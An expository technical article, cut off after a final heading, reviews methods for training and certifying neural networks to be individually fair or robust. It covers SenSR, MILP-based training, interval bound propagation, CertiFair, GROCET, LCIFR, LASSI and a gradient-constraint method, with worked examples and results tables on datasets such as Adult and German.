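Yurochkin and colleagues write that SenSR provably trains individually fair models, while Benussi and colleagues write that it offers no formal guarantees. The two groups mean different kinds of fairness. Yurochkin and colleagues prove that the worst average loss on the training data approaches its value in the population as the data grows, provided that the learned metric becomes accurate too. The trained model is then fair in this average sense, if a fair and accurate model exists and the optimisation finds the best one. They acknowledge that their audit detects only aggregate violations.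 If changing the sensitive attributes raises the loss by 2 for one person in a thousand, the average rises by only 0.002, but the ε-δ definition requires a bound for that person too.

*SenSeI* (2020), a later method in the same line of work, tries more directly to keep the output the same across a set of comparable inputs.

### Results on four datasets

Benussi and colleagues tested the methods on Adult, the credit datasets Credit and German, and Crime, where the network predicts a community's rate of violent crime. They trained networks with one or two hidden layers and up to 64 units per layer, and certified every network with the Mahalanobis metric at ε = 0.2. They used the same learning rates and numbers of training passes for SenSR and the MILP method. They trained a third group of networks without the sensitive features.

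The table gives the average certified difference in score for the three classification tasks, with balanced accuracy in brackets.

| Dataset | Sensitive features removed | SenSR | MILP training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.848 (0.718) | 0.063 (0.743) | 0.006 (0.761) |
| Credit | 0.230 (0.648) | 0.024 (0.687) | 0.008 (0.699) |
| German | 0.090 (0.623) | 0.107 (0.719) | 0.002 (0.719) |

MILP training produced the lowest certified difference on every dataset without reducing balanced accuracy. Benussi and colleagues report the same ranking on Crime. Group fairness, measured by how much error rates differ between groups, improved less clearly. On this measure, MILP training was better than SenSR on Credit but slightly worse on Adult and German. MILP training takes hours per network, compared with seconds for SenSR.

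On Adult, plain accuracy was 71.5% with MILP training, compared with 83.1% for the networks without sensitive features and 76% for always predicting the lower income. The MILP-trained networks' balanced accuracy of 0.761 shows that they do distinguish between the two classes. They classify more of the smaller class correctly and make more mistakes on the larger one.

The scores may also lie very close together, which balanced accuracy would not reveal. If two people differ only in numerical features and are 2 apart under the metric, ten steps of 0.2 connect them. If the certified difference is 0.006 per step, their scores can differ by at most 0.06. The network can still put them in different classes, but only if both scores are within 0.06 of the threshold.

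Benussi and colleagues report that, for networks with more than one hidden layer, MILP training outperformed SenSR by an average factor of 27,739, and the networks without sensitive features by 78,598. These factors are much larger than those calculated from the averages in the table, which are about 10 for Adult, 3 for Credit and 54 for German. For their largest MILP-trained network, with 100 units on Adult, the certified differences were 0.042 and 0.00072, a factor of 58.

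A few denominators near zero can make an average of ratios this large. Suppose SenSR's certified difference is 0.05 for each of three networks, and MILP training reduces it to 0.005, 0.001 and 0.000001. The reduction factors are 10, 50 and 50,000, which average 16,687, but the third network is hardly fairer in practice than the second. Where scores are probabilities, SenSR's difference is at most 1, so a factor of 27,739 requires the MILP-trained network's certified difference to be below 0.00004. That is close to the solver's precision of 0.00001, below which the ratio has little meaning. The certified differences themselves are more informative. A drop from 0.063 to 0.006 matters to applicants whose scores are within a few percentage points of the threshold, but a drop from 0.001 to 0.000001 affects almost nobody, even though its ratio is much larger.

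### Does training at ε = 0.2 guarantee a better certificate?

Benussi and colleagues also compared the certified differences at other values of ε. They write that their method is guaranteed to outperform SenSR up to ε = 0.2, the value used in training, because it rests on formal certificates. They do not claim this guarantee beyond 0.2, although their networks also did better there.

The one-unit network provides a counterexample. Suppose the training set contains only the example (0.5, 0), and training lowers the constant from −0.6 to −1.1, so that the score becomes ReLU(x + 0.5s − 1.1). Everyone similar to the training example now scores 0, so the fairness penalty is zero. But (1, 0) scores 0 and (1, 1) scores 0.4, and the maximum difference over all similar pairs is 0.4. A second network with the score 0.5x + 0.1s has a maximum difference of 0.15, both at the training example and over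 all similar pairs. The first network therefore has the worse certificate despite its zero penalty, and SenSR would have the better one if it happened to produce the second network.

More data narrows the gap, but closing it takes a very large number of examples. Suppose every possible person is within r of some training example, and the solver searches within ε + r of each example and finds no score that differs from the example's by more than D. Any two similar people are then both within ε + r of the same example, so their scores differ by at most 2D. For ten numerical features scaled from 0 to 1, a metric that uses the largest difference across features, and r = 0.1, this requires at least 5¹⁰ examples, or about 9.8 million, while the Adult dataset has 45,222.

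Even around the training examples, the method does not guarantee a smaller difference than SenSR achieves. The loss balances unfairness against prediction errors, and gradient descent may end at a poor solution. On Credit, Benussi and colleagues trained a network with 8 hidden units from five random starting points, and the certified differences after MILP training had a standard deviation of 0.12. Since these differences cannot be negative, at least one must have exceeded 0.2. SenSR's average on Credit was 0.024, although its own results varied even more between starting points. MILP training usually produces the better certificate in these experiments, but confirming that it has done so for a particular network requires certifying that network after training.

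### Letting the solver choose the weights

A solver can also fit the model directly, as *Responsible Machine Learning via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2025) describes. It does so under constraints such as statistical parity, which requires equal shares of favourable decisions for different groups, and enforces them exactly on the training data. Such constraints usually make the problem harder to solve because they link the decisions for all training examples. They also concern group averages rather than similar individuals.

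*Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (Ma, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to individual fairness in already trained networks. Its method, ProF, takes 100 people from the training data and requires each to receive the same class as everyone similar to them. Gradient descent first adjusts the hidden layers so that similar people produce similar values in the last hidden layer. The solver then finds the smallest change to the output layer that satisfies the requirement for all 100.

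With the hidden layers fixed, the score is linear in the remaining weights, so the solver avoids the products of weights that make most constraints on neural networks intractable. The weights that give everyone in a group the same class still do not form a convex set, so ProF uses a 0/1 variable for each of the 100 people to decide whether that person's whole group is classified as positive or negative.

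The solver also needs a description of the values that each group can produce in the last hidden layer, and a loose description makes it change the weights more than necessary. In an example from Ma and colleagues, the score is 1 − 0.1h₁ − 0.1h₂, where h₁ and h₂ each range from 0 to 14, but h₁ is high only for people whose h₂ is low. A description that gives only the two ranges allows both to be 14 at once. The score could then fall to −1.8, and keeping it from going negative would mean weakening both weights from −0.1 to about −0.036. Linear bounds that keep track of the inputs show that h₁ + h₂ never exceeds 19.6, so weights of −0.051 are enough.

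Ma and colleagues tested ProF on four datasets, including Adult and German, with sex, race or age as the sensitive attribute. It removed every violation for the 100 chosen people. Across the complete datasets, it cut the average share of people whose class could change with the sensitive attribute from 10.6% to 0.43%, and among 100,000 random inputs it cut the share from 4.8% to 0.33%. The best competing method cut these shares to 3.0% and 1.3%. ProF's accuracy fell by 2.3 percentage points on average.

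In further tests, people also counted as similar if their weekly working hours differed by up to 1. A network can give each of 100 people the same class as everyone similar to them and still take working hours into account. If it had to do this for everyone, working hours could not affect the class at all, because any difference in hours can be split into steps of at most one hour, and no step could change the class.

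The proof covers only the 100 people and those similar to them. With race as the sensitive attribute, 1.5% of the people in the Adult dataset could still receive a different class if their recorded race changed, down from 4.2% before the repair. One automated search still found 74% as many discriminatory inputs in the repaired network as in the original.

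## Replacing the solver with differentiable bounds

Training with a MILP solver takes hours even for a small network, and the loss covers only people similar to someone in the training data. Bound propagation replaces the solver's search with a quick calculation. It passes a set of inputs through the network at once, layer by layer, and returns a range that is certain to contain every output for that set. This range gives an upper limit on the worst violation. The limit is a formula in the weights, so gradient descent can lower it directly. A low enough limit proves the property for every input in the set. Researchers call this approach certified training.

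### Passing intervals through a network

The simplest version is interval bound propagation (IBP), which keeps one interval for each unit. If the inputs to a layer have intervals with centres c and half-widths r, the intervals for the weighted sums Wx + b have

centres Wc + b and half-widths |W|r

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. ReLU never reverses the order of two numbers, so one can simply apply it to both ends of each interval. The whole calculation costs about as much as evaluating the network twice.

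Consider a network with one input and two hidden units:

f(x) = 10 · ReLU(x − 0.45) − 10 · ReLU(x − 0.55)

Its score is 0 up to x = 0.45, rises to 1 at x = 0.55 and stays there. The decision threshold is 0.5. If the network must be robust at radius 0.1 around a training example at x = 0.8, it meets the requirement, because the score is 1 for every x from 0.7 to 0.9. But interval propagation gives a range of 0.25 to 0.45 for the first unit and 0.15 to 0.35 for the second. The resulting lower bound on the output is 10 × 0.25 − 10 × 0.35 = −1, and the upper bound is 3. Each bound combines the lowest value of one unit with the highest value of the other, which can't occur together because both units rise with x.

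Training on the lower limit of −1 therefore changes a network whose answers were already stable. A gentler slope is one way to raise the limit:

f(x) = 2 · ReLU(x − 0.25) − 2 · ReLU(x − 0.75)

The units now range from 0.45 to 0.65 and from 0 to 0.15, so the score lies between 0.6 and 1.3, and the bound proves robustness. The second network is easier to certify but no more robust than the first, because both have their boundary at 0.5 and classify every input identically. Its scores are also less decisive, with the input 0.6 scoring 0.7 instead of 1. This hardly matters here, but a network that recognises photographs needs many units that partly cancel each other, and the same pressure towards flat functions reduces its accuracy.

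With several classes, the trainer computes a lower bound on the correct class's lead over each rival and calculates the cross-entropy loss from these bounds. De Palma (2026) explains in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* that this loss is never below the true worst-case loss. If every bound is positive, the network is locally robust at that example.

Keeping two linear functions of the input for each unit, one above its value and one below, gives tighter bounds than a fixed interval. For the steep network, both units are active between 0.7 and 0.9, so the two linear expressions cancel and the score is exactly 1. In experiments, though, training on intervals usually produces better networks, even though the linear bounds are tighter. De Palma attributes this to the smoother loss that intervals produce. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*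 (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) also cites earlier work which found that training on intervals makes the intervals more accurate for the trained network.

A network can become so well adapted to interval bounds that other bounds certify fewer cases on it. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) reports this for models that process sequences. In two training runs of the Mamba architecture, intervals certified 46% and 51% of the test cases, while CROWN-IBP, which combines intervals with linear bounds, certified 9% in each.

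### Certified training for local robustness in 2026

Researchers have developed these methods mainly for images, with a limit on how much each pixel value may change. They compare networks by clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test images classified correctly, and certified accuracy, the share that a verifier also proves locally robust.

Most recent methods weaken the pressure towards flat functions by mixing the interval loss with the loss on an attack. One of them, MTL-IBP, minimises

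(1 − α) · L_attack + α · L_IBP

The true worst-case loss is at least the attack loss and at most the interval loss. The mixture of the two can be above or below it, so a low training loss is not a guarantee, and a verifier has to check the trained network. Another method, SABR, computes intervals only for a small box around the input that the attack finds.

A small α can be enough. Melis and colleagues varied α between 0.0005 and 0.05 on Tiny-ImageNet. As α fell, clean accuracy and accuracy under attack kept rising, while certified accuracy rose at first and then dropped sharply. Their method, AD-CERT, also changes the attack term. It first trains a teacher network on attacks alone, then trains a second network to give the teacher's answers even under attack.

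Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, tested whether the reported progress came from better methods or better tuning. They tuned four methods with the same automatic search. The table gives clean accuracy followed by certified accuracy. The figures for IBP and MTL-IBP come from this search, and the rest come from Melis and colleagues. SortNet is a network with a Lipschitz constant of 1.

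| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Tiny-ImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks only (the teacher) | 88.7% / about 0% | 73.6% / about 0% | 46.8% / about 0% |
| IBP | 69.2% / 56.0% | 51.0% / 35.4% | 32.1% / 21.6% |
| MTL-IBP | 79.9% / 64.5% | 54.2% / 35.3% | 39.8% / 30.7% |
| AD-CERT | 79.2% / 65.1% | 53.7% / 35.8% | 40.1% / 28.2% |
| SortNet | 67.7% / 56.9% | 54.8% / 40.4% | 25.7% / 18.2% |

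The zeros for the teachers mean the verifier could not prove robustness for any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds per image. Many of the teachers' answers are probably still stable, since a strong set of attacks failed on 72.4% of the CIFAR-10 images at 2/255.

Careful tuning can matter more than a new loss. On Tiny-ImageNet, AD-CERT's 28.2% improved on the 27.7% previously reported for MTL-IBP, but Kaulen and colleagues raised MTL-IBP to 30.7% by finding better settings. At the larger radius on CIFAR-10, they found little progress since the original interval method. They note that researchers commonly tune their methods on the test set, and they did the same for their figures above to keep the comparison fair. When they tuned on separate data instead, every method did worse on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, so the published figures are somewhat too high.

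All of these certificates apply to the neighbourhoods of test images. A calculation for global robustness or fairness has to cover pairs of inputs from the whole input space.

### CertiFair's two penalties

*CertiFair* (Khedr and Shoukry, 2022) applies certified training to individual fairness. It requires two people to receive the same class if they differ on each feature by no more than that feature's tolerance. The network's output f is a probability, and the class depends on whether f exceeds 0.5.

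Their first penalty covers only the surroundings of the training examples, as with the images above. For each example, bound propagation computes a lower and an upper bound on the score among all similar people, and the penalty is the prediction loss at the bound further from the correct label.

The second penalty is meant to cover the whole domain D, the box of all admissible inputs. The quantity they would like to reduce is the largest difference in score between similar people:

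max |f(x) − f(x′)| over all similar x and x′ in D

Bound propagation on the product network gives an upper bound B on the difference between the two outputs. The training loss is λB plus (1 − λ) times the average prediction loss. The penalty λB does not depend on the training examples.

To obtain B, however, Khedr and Shoukry drop the condition that x and x′ are similar. B is therefore an upper bound on the largest difference in score between any two people in the domain, however different they are. They prove that the network is fair if B is zero after training. This is correct, but B can be zero only if everyone in the domain has the same score, so the proposition guarantees fairness only for constant networks. They point out that a network can also be fair when B is positive, and they run a verifier after training to check whether it is fair.

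Without the condition, an exact version of the penalty would be the same for the two small networks above. Both have scores that range from 0 to 1 over the domain from 0 to 1, so the largest difference in score between any two inputs is 1 for each. For inputs at most 0.1 apart, the largest difference is 1 for the steep network but only 0.2 for the gentle one. In practice the penalty does differ between them, because the interval bound is loose and gives B = 10 for the steep network and B = 2 for the gentle one. The penalty therefore acts as a general pressure towards smaller weights. It can still improve fairness, probably because the prediction loss keeps the weights from shrinking on features that predict the outcome well, and a sensitive attribute often adds little to what those features predict.

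### How fair the trained networks were

Khedr and Shoukry trained networks with two hidden layers of 20 or 30 units. To measure fairness, they divided the input space into partitions, one for each combination of categorical features, and ran a complete verifier on each. Their "certified global fairness" is the share of partitions without a counterexample, and each partition counts equally, however few people belong to it. On the German credit data, all the percentages are multiples of 1/81, which suggests 81 partitions.

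The table gives test accuracy followed by the share of certified partitions. Two people could count as similar even if they differed in the sensitive attribute and slightly in their numerical features.

| Dataset | No fairness penalty | Penalty around training examples | Penalty over the whole domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 84.55% / 6.40% | 83.81% / 61.92% | 82.34% / 100% |
| German | 75.30% / 8.64% | 70.00% / 86.41% | 73.00% / 95.06% |
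| COMPAS | 68.30% / 47.22% | 63.19% / 100% | 65.08% / 100% |
| Law School | 87.60% / 6.87% | 78.69% / 78.54% | 79.92% / 51.87% |

On Adult, the global penalty raised certified fairness from 6.40% to 100% and lowered accuracy by 2.2 percentage points. The network still predicted a high income for 17.4% of people, compared with 20.8% without the penalty, so it had not learned to give everyone the same prediction. On Law School, the global penalty did worse than the local one. Only about half the partitions were certified, accuracy fell by almost eight points, and the share of positive predictions fell from 21.5% to 9.1%. Khedr and Shoukry suspect that the network was too small to meet both goals.

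The weight λ works only within a fairly narrow range. On the German data, λ = 0.0001 left certified fairness at 8.64%, the same as without a penalty. Certified fairness rose to 66.66% at λ = 0.005, 95.06% at 0.01 and 98.76% at 0.02, while accuracy stayed between 72% and 73%. At λ = 0.05 every partition passed, but accuracy fell to 66.33%. Labeling everyone a good credit risk would be about as accurate, since 70% of the people in this dataset are good risks.

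Another experiment on Adult compared fairness around the training data with fairness in the whole domain. With a tolerance of 0.03 on features scaled from 0 to 1, the verifier found no counterexample near any training example, which gives a local fairness of 100%. Across the whole domain, however, it certified only 65.98% of the partitions. Checks around the data can therefore all succeed and still miss violations elsewhere.

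The other rows of that experiment are harder to interpret. Certified global fairness was 6.56% at a tolerance of 0.02, 65.98% at 0.03 and 6.40% at 0.05. For a single network, the certified share cannot rise with the tolerance, because a larger tolerance only adds pairs that could violate the property. Either the rows come from different networks or the verifier left some partitions undecided. The Adult network trained without a penalty has a similar problem. It scored 1.77% when the numerical features had to match exactly and 6.40% when they could differ, although exact matching is easier to satisfy. Different choices of sensitive attribute could explain this, but comparisons between such figures need caution.

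### A certified partition has only one class

The 100% figure for Adult also implies that the classifier assigns a single class within each certified partition, provided that similar people may differ by a positive tolerance in each numerical feature. A partition fixes the categorical features and lets the numerical ones vary within a box. Any two points in the box can be connected by a series of changes small enough to stay within the tolerance, and certification means that none of these changes alters the class. If similar people may also differ in the sensitive attribute, the class is the same for every value of that attribute.

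A network that passes in every partition ignores the numerical features when it chooses a class, so it could be replaced with a table listing a class for each combination of the non-sensitive categorical features. On Adult, such a table could apparently reach 82.34% accuracy, because categories such as occupation and marital status predict income well. But age and weekly working hours would have no effect on anyone's prediction.

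This conclusion assumes that the verifier covers the whole box, that every numerical feature has a positive tolerance, and that the features are real-valued or have gaps no larger than their tolerances. Ages in the Adult data run from 17 to 90, so one year is about 0.014 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is below the smallest tolerance in the experiment. But if the data codes education in whole levels from 1 to 16, one level is 0.067. Education could then still affect the class at a tolerance of 0.05, provided that the verifier considers only whole levels.

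The same reasoning may explain the Law School result. Predictions on that dataset rely on two academic scores, an admission test and a grade average, and neither can influence the class in a certified partition. When Khedr and Shoukry required numerical features to match exactly, which removes this restriction, accuracy under the global penalty fell only to 84.90% and the certified share rose to 70.10%. But under that definition, deleting the sensitive attribute would be enough to certify every partition.

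The single class per partition is also why Athavale and colleagues object to partitioning. They conclude that it can address fairness but not robustness, because for robustness the class usually has to be able to change as a continuous input changes. They add that the verifier misses violations between inputs in different partitions because it never compares them. Their confidence threshold would let age or working hours change the prediction wherever the network's confidence is low.

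### Bounding the change between two inputs

A bound can keep the similarity condition if it tracks the difference between two inputs instead of the inputs themselves. *A Tool for Neural Network Global Robustness Certification and Training* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) does this with a program called GROCET. The property is the score tolerance with δ and ε swapped, so δ limits the change in each feature and ε limits the change in the output.

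Let Δ be the difference between the two values of a unit before ReLU. A weighted sum passes differences on exactly, as WΔ, and the constants cancel. After ReLU, the difference is always between 0 and Δ, whatever the unit's value was. If Δ lies between −u and u, the difference after ReLU therefore lies between

Δ/2 − u/2 and Δ/2 + u/2

These bounds are linear in Δ, so the program can combine them through all the layers to bound the change in output. The result holds for the entire input space because the calculation doesn't depend on where the inputs are.

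For the steep network and δ = 0.1, each unit's difference lies between Δ/2 − 0.05 and Δ/2 + 0.05, so the output can change by at most 10(Δ/2 + 0.05) − 10(Δ/2 − 0.05) = 1. The same calculation gives 0.2 for the gentle network. Both limits are exact here. Unlike the bound in CertiFair, they depend on how much the score can change between nearby inputs.

In larger networks the limits become loose, because the calculation allows a unit to pass on anything from 0 to Δ, even if the unit is always active and so passes on all of Δ. GROCET can tighten the limits by handling positive and negative differences separately, but it leaves this step out of training to keep the limit differentiable. Without this step, doubling δ doubles every range in the calculation, so the limit is equivalent to a Lipschitz bound, with distance measured by the largest change in any feature.

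Wang and colleagues add the width of the output range to the training loss. The computation this penalty needs does not depend on the number of training examples in a batch, since one calculation covers all inputs. They tested it on two networks and reported the limits for two of the ten outputs. On handwritten digits, accuracy rose from 95.80% to 96.88%, while one limit fell from 0.666 to 0.590 and the other rose from 0.718 to 0.746. On CIFAR-10, the limits fell from 848 and 867 to 55.8 and 70.0, but accuracy also fell, from 75.64% to 69.41%. The new penalty had replaced the usual penalty on large weights, and they suspect overfitting because accuracy on the training data rose to 87.82%.

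Even the improved CIFAR-10 limits are probably too loose to be useful. They apply to changes of at most 0.001 in each pixel value, about a quarter of a brightness step if the values run from 0 to 1. Attacks of that size on the original network never changed either score by more than about 1.1. Wang and colleagues don't report results for such attacks on the retrained network, so training may have tightened the limits without making the scores much more stable.

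### Fair representations

Another approach splits the network in two and certifies one person at a time. An encoder turns each person's data into a list of numbers, called a representation, and places similar people close together. A classifier then predicts a class from the representation alone. If the classifier is robust over a region that contains the representations of everyone similar to a given person, all of these people receive the same class.

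In *Learning Certified Individually Fair Representations*, Ruoss, Balunović and colleagues (2020) have a regulator define similarity, a data producer train the encoder, and a data consumer train the classifier. The consumer does not need to know the similarity rule. Their tool, LCIFR, trains the encoder on counterexamples. For each person, a gradient search looks for a similar person whose representation is too far away, and the update moves the two representations closer together. A second term in the loss keeps the representation useful for prediction.

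The search proves nothing by itself, so after training the producer uses a MILP solver to compute the greatest distance ε between a person's representation z and that of anyone similar. The consumer then uses a solver to prove that the classifier assigns the same class to every point within ε of z. The two steps take 0.02 to 1.23 seconds per person on average, depending on the dataset. The proof can fail even for a person who is treated fairly, because some points within ε of z don't represent anyone similar.

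In one test, people counted as similar even if they differed in certain categorical attributes and slightly in their numerical ones. On Adult, LCIFR raised the share of certified people in the test set from 47.5% to 97.6%, and accuracy fell from 83.3% to 81.3%. On Crime, the certified share rose from 6.2% to 63.3%. Law School was again the most difficult dataset, and its certified share rose from 11.6% to 28.9%. Ruoss and colleagues attribute this to the low weight they gave to fairness there, which was a hundredth of the weight for Adult.

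Each certificate covers one person and everyone similar to that person. If Anna has a certificate and Ben is similar to her, Ben receives Anna's class whether or not he has a certificate. Two similar people can therefore receive conflicting decisions only if neither has a certificate, so LCIFR could serve as a classifier with a rejection class if it output ⊥ whenever the check failed. Without rejection, the 97.6% on Adult applies only to people in the test set, and conflicts remain possible elsewhere in the input space.

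The division of labour also requires an honest producer, as Ruoss and colleagues warn. The consumer receives z and ε but cannot check that the region contains everyone similar.

For photographs, it is hard even to define similarity, since two pictures of the same face with different skin tones differ in thousands of pixels. Peychev, Ruoss and colleagues (2021), in *Latent Space Smoothing for Individually Fair Representations*, define it with a generative model, a network that can turn an image into a code and the code back into the same image. They average the codes of faces labelled as pale and of all other faces, and take the difference a between the two averages. Moving a code z along a changes the skin tone. The people similar to z are then those with the codes

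z + t · a, for t between −1 and 1

Their method, LASSI, trains an encoder to give all points on this line segment nearly the same representation. It then adds random noise to the codes many times to compute a smoothed representation and the radius of a ball around it that contains the smoothed representations of the whole segment. Applying the same technique, randomized smoothing, to the classifier gives a second radius, within which the class does not change. If the second radius is larger than the first, the person is certified. This avoids solvers, which cannot handle networks of this size, but each certificate holds only with high probability.

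When the task was to predict smiling in celebrity photographs, with skin tone as the sensitive attribute, LASSI raised the certified share from 0.6% to 98.0%, while accuracy fell from 86.3% to 85.9%. Adding generated images to the training data raised it to only 12.2%. When skin tone, age and hair colour could vary together, LASSI certified 86.5%. These shares come from 312 test images, because certifying one image can take six seconds.

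The benefit depends heavily on how one computes the direction a. When Peychev and colleagues took it from a linear classifier for pale skin, ordinary training certified 34.0% and adding generated images certified 90.3%, compared with 98.8% for LASSI. Different directions produce different sets of similar people, so a certificate for one direction does not apply to another. Peychev and colleagues also warn that the segment may omit faces that a person would consider similar, and the certificate does not cover those.

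## Designing the model or the update so that the property always holds

The certificates for fair representations are calculated after training, and the calculation can fail. A guarantee by construction avoids this because it holds for whatever weights training produces. The rejection class provides one such guarantee. Much simpler designs also provide one if two people count as similar only when they match on everything except their sensitive attributes.

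### Deleting the attribute or averaging over it

A model that takes only a person's non-sensitive features as input gives the same score to any two people who differ only in the sensitive attribute. This design is known as fairness through unawareness. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) notes that any model meets this definition if the sensitive attribute is not among its inputs.

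One can also train a model on all the features, including s, and then average its scores over every value of the attribute:

f̄(x) = Σ π(s′) · f(x, s′), summed over all values s′

The weights π(s′) are fixed and add up to one. The person's own value of s does not appear on the right-hand side, so for any model f, two people with the same x always receive the same score. As with taking the highest score, each prediction requires evaluating f once for every combination of sensitive values. That means ten evaluations for two sexes and five racial categories, and 740 if age also counts as sensitive and runs from 17 to 90. A linear model needs only one evaluation because averaging only changes its constant.

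Both designs satisfy the property exactly, but they can treat the same people differently. *Learning from Discriminatory Training Data* (Grabowicz, Perello and Takatsu, 2019) gives the example of a lender who sets interest rates by the formula β − x₁ + z, where x₁ is the applicant's relative salary and z encodes race. The data also contains a postcode score x₂, which the lender ignores but which has correlation r with race. A regression without z uses the postcode score as a substitute and learns β − x₁ + r·x₂. A regression with z learns the lender's actual formula, and averaging then replaces z with a constant. Suppose r = 0.6 and all variables have a standard deviation of 1. Two applicants with the same salary whose postcode scores differ by 2 then pay rates 1.2 points apart under the model without race, and the same rate under the averaged model.

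Grabowicz and colleagues choose the weights π that minimise the training loss, keeping the model fixed. They prove that the averaged model approaches the non-discriminatory formula, up to a constant, as the amount of data grows. The proof assumes that discrimination adds an amount that depends only on z, and that the model can represent the process behind the data.

*Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) makes the same comparison for insurance. A price based on x alone is also an average over the sensitive attribute, but its weights depend on x. Suppose men cost an insurer 200 on average and women 100, whatever their occupation. The best price that ignores sex is 190 in an occupation where 90% of workers are men and 150 in one where half are. A woman in the first occupation pays 40 more because most of her coworkers are men. With fixed weights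 of one half, everyone pays 150. The two methods give the same price if sex does not predict costs once x is known.

### Features that reveal the attribute

Neither design guarantees fairness under a metric that can count people as similar when they differ in features correlated with the protected attribute. If the metric gives postcode no weight, the two loan applicants are at distance zero, yet the model without race charges one of them 1.2 points more. The averaged model treats them equally only because the lender's formula ignores postcode. Averaging over race would not have removed a postcode term from the formula.

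One response is to delete the revealing features too, but they can be hard to find. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) gives the name on a CV as an example of a single feature that reveals gender, and a person's browsing history as an example of a revealing combination. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026) calls the first kind a simple proxy and the second a complex proxy. Checking features one at a time can miss a complex proxy. Suppose two yes/no features are each equally common in both groups, but their answers always match in one group and never match in the other. Neither feature correlates with group membership, yet together they reveal it with certainty.

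Yurochkin and colleagues tested a stronger form of deletion on the Adult dataset. They removed sex, race, and the weighted combination of the remaining features that best predicted sex. Changing the recorded sex or race then never changed the class. But when they made two copies of each person, one listed as a husband and one as a wife, 13.2% of the pairs received different classes. The share was 15.2% for an ordinary network and 6.6% for SenSR, whose balanced accuracy was about four points lower.

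Benussi and colleagues trained networks without the main sensitive features, using one to four hidden layers and 8 to 64 units per layer. Every network had a certified difference in score above 0.5 for people 0.25 apart, although the difference tended to be smaller in networks with more layers.

These figures are upper bounds, so a pair with such a difference may not exist. They also include differences unrelated to proxies. Under Benussi and colleagues' weighted metric, every non-sensitive numerical feature may change by up to ε. If those features run from 0 to 1 and the score rises from 0.02 to 0.98 as they vary, four steps of 0.25 cover the whole range, so at least one step must change the score by 0.24 or more. This would be true even of a network that used only legitimate features. The experiment therefore shows that deletion gives no useful certificate under these metrics, but it does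 not measure how much discrimination passes through proxies.

### A fair start and updates meant to keep it fair

Zhang and Sun train a network that takes the sensitive attribute s as an input, and try to keep it fair at every step. They count the network as fair if it gives the same class to any two people who differ only in s, anywhere in the input space. Deleting s from the input guarantees the same property, so their method does not address proxies.

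Training begins from a network that is provably fair. Zhang and Sun give this network tiny random weights, for example e⁻¹⁰ (about 0.000045) with a random sign. Setting all weights to zero would also be fair, because everyone would receive the same output, but gradient descent can hardly improve such a network. They then run Fairify, a fairness verifier, to prove that the predicted class never depends on s. It succeeded for all six datasets, in 2 to 38 minutes each. On a fully trained network for Adult, Fairify got through only 21 of 16,000 parts of the input space in 178 minutes, finding violations in 15 and leaving 6 undecided. The starting network is probably easier to verify because it hardly distinguishes between people. Its accuracy on Adult was 75.4%, about what one gets by always predicting the lower income.

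The next step is a rule for updates. Consider the gradient of the network's score with respect to a single weight, computed for the same x and each possible value of s. Zhang and Sun state that a fair network remains fair after an update if every weight meets at least one of these conditions for every x:

- The gradients for the different values of s add up to zero.
- The gradients are the same for all values of s.

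Under the first condition, the contributions of the different values cancel, so the weight does not change. Under the second, adjusting the weight changes the score by the same amount for every value of s.

The gradients will not cancel if the training data contains more men than women, or if men and women have different outcomes. Zhang and Sun therefore randomise the attribute with a technique from survey research called randomised response. People answer a sensitive question truthfully only with a certain probability, so a single answer reveals little about them. In training, if the attribute has k possible values, the program keeps the true value with probability

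p = e^γ / (e^γ + k − 1)

and otherwise picks one of the other values at random. With two values, γ = 0 gives p = 0.5 and γ = ln 3 gives p = 0.75. The program makes a new draw each time it computes a gradient. Before training, Zhang and Sun look for a γ that makes the expected gradients zero.

Zhang and Sun's main theorem covers a single update of a fair network. They assume that, for every x, the expected gradient is zero for all weights up to the point in the network where the influence of s disappears, and they conclude that the updated network "is expected to be individually fair". The proof also needs the variance of the units' values to approach zero. From this theorem, they conclude that a network that starts fair is guaranteed to be fair at the end of training.

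### Measured fairness and accuracy

Zhang and Sun tested their method with six-layer networks, using 20% of each dataset for testing. They measured fairness by changing each test person's sensitive attribute and checking whether the predicted class changed. The table gives accuracy and then the share of people whose predicted class stayed the same, but only accuracy for the starting networks.

| Dataset and attribute | Starting network | Ordinary training | LCIFR | MILP training | Zhang and Sun |
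|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, gender | 75.4% | 83.3% / 96.4% | 83.1% / 100% | 83.1% / 94.7% | 83.2% / 100% |
| Bank, age | 71.0% | 89.0% / 84.2% | 88.5% / 99.9% | 88.0% / 96.9% | 88.5% / 100% |
| German, gender | 75.6% | 75.5% / 87.0% | 75.0% / 100% | 75.0% / 90.0% | 75.0% / 100% |
| COMPAS, race | 55.6% | 72.5% / 90.1% | 66.4% / 100% | 56.0% / 95.7% | 67.8% / 100% |
| Health, gender | 68.0% | 80.7% / 64.1% | 80.9% / 99.1% | 70.1% / 96.6% | 80.7% / 100% |
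| Law School, gender | 73.7% | 84.4% / 25.6% | 84.4% / 51.1% | 75.7% / 98.6% | 84.4% / 100% |

With Zhang and Sun's method, no test person's class changed. The result was the same in three further comparisons, which used age or race as the sensitive attribute on Adult and age on German. Across all nine comparisons, accuracy was on average 0.7 percentage points lower than with ordinary training, but on COMPAS it was 4.8 points lower. Training for 100 passes through the Adult data took 122 seconds, 2% longer than ordinary training and about a quarter of the time LCIFR needed. The method also ran on a network with 8.4 million parameters, which reached 84.9% accuracy on Adult.

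Some of these accuracies are poor measures of how useful the networks are. On German, the starting network was already as accurate as the trained one. In the Bank dataset, the task is to predict who will open a term deposit. About 88% of clients do not, so always predicting "no" would come close to the best result. Zhang and Sun do not give balanced accuracy.

The comparison with MILP training is also uneven. MILP training limits differences in score under a wider metric, so people close to the threshold can still change class. Zhang and Sun's measure counts every such change, however small the difference in score, but does not test whether changing correlated features alters the decision.

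### Is the guarantee exact?

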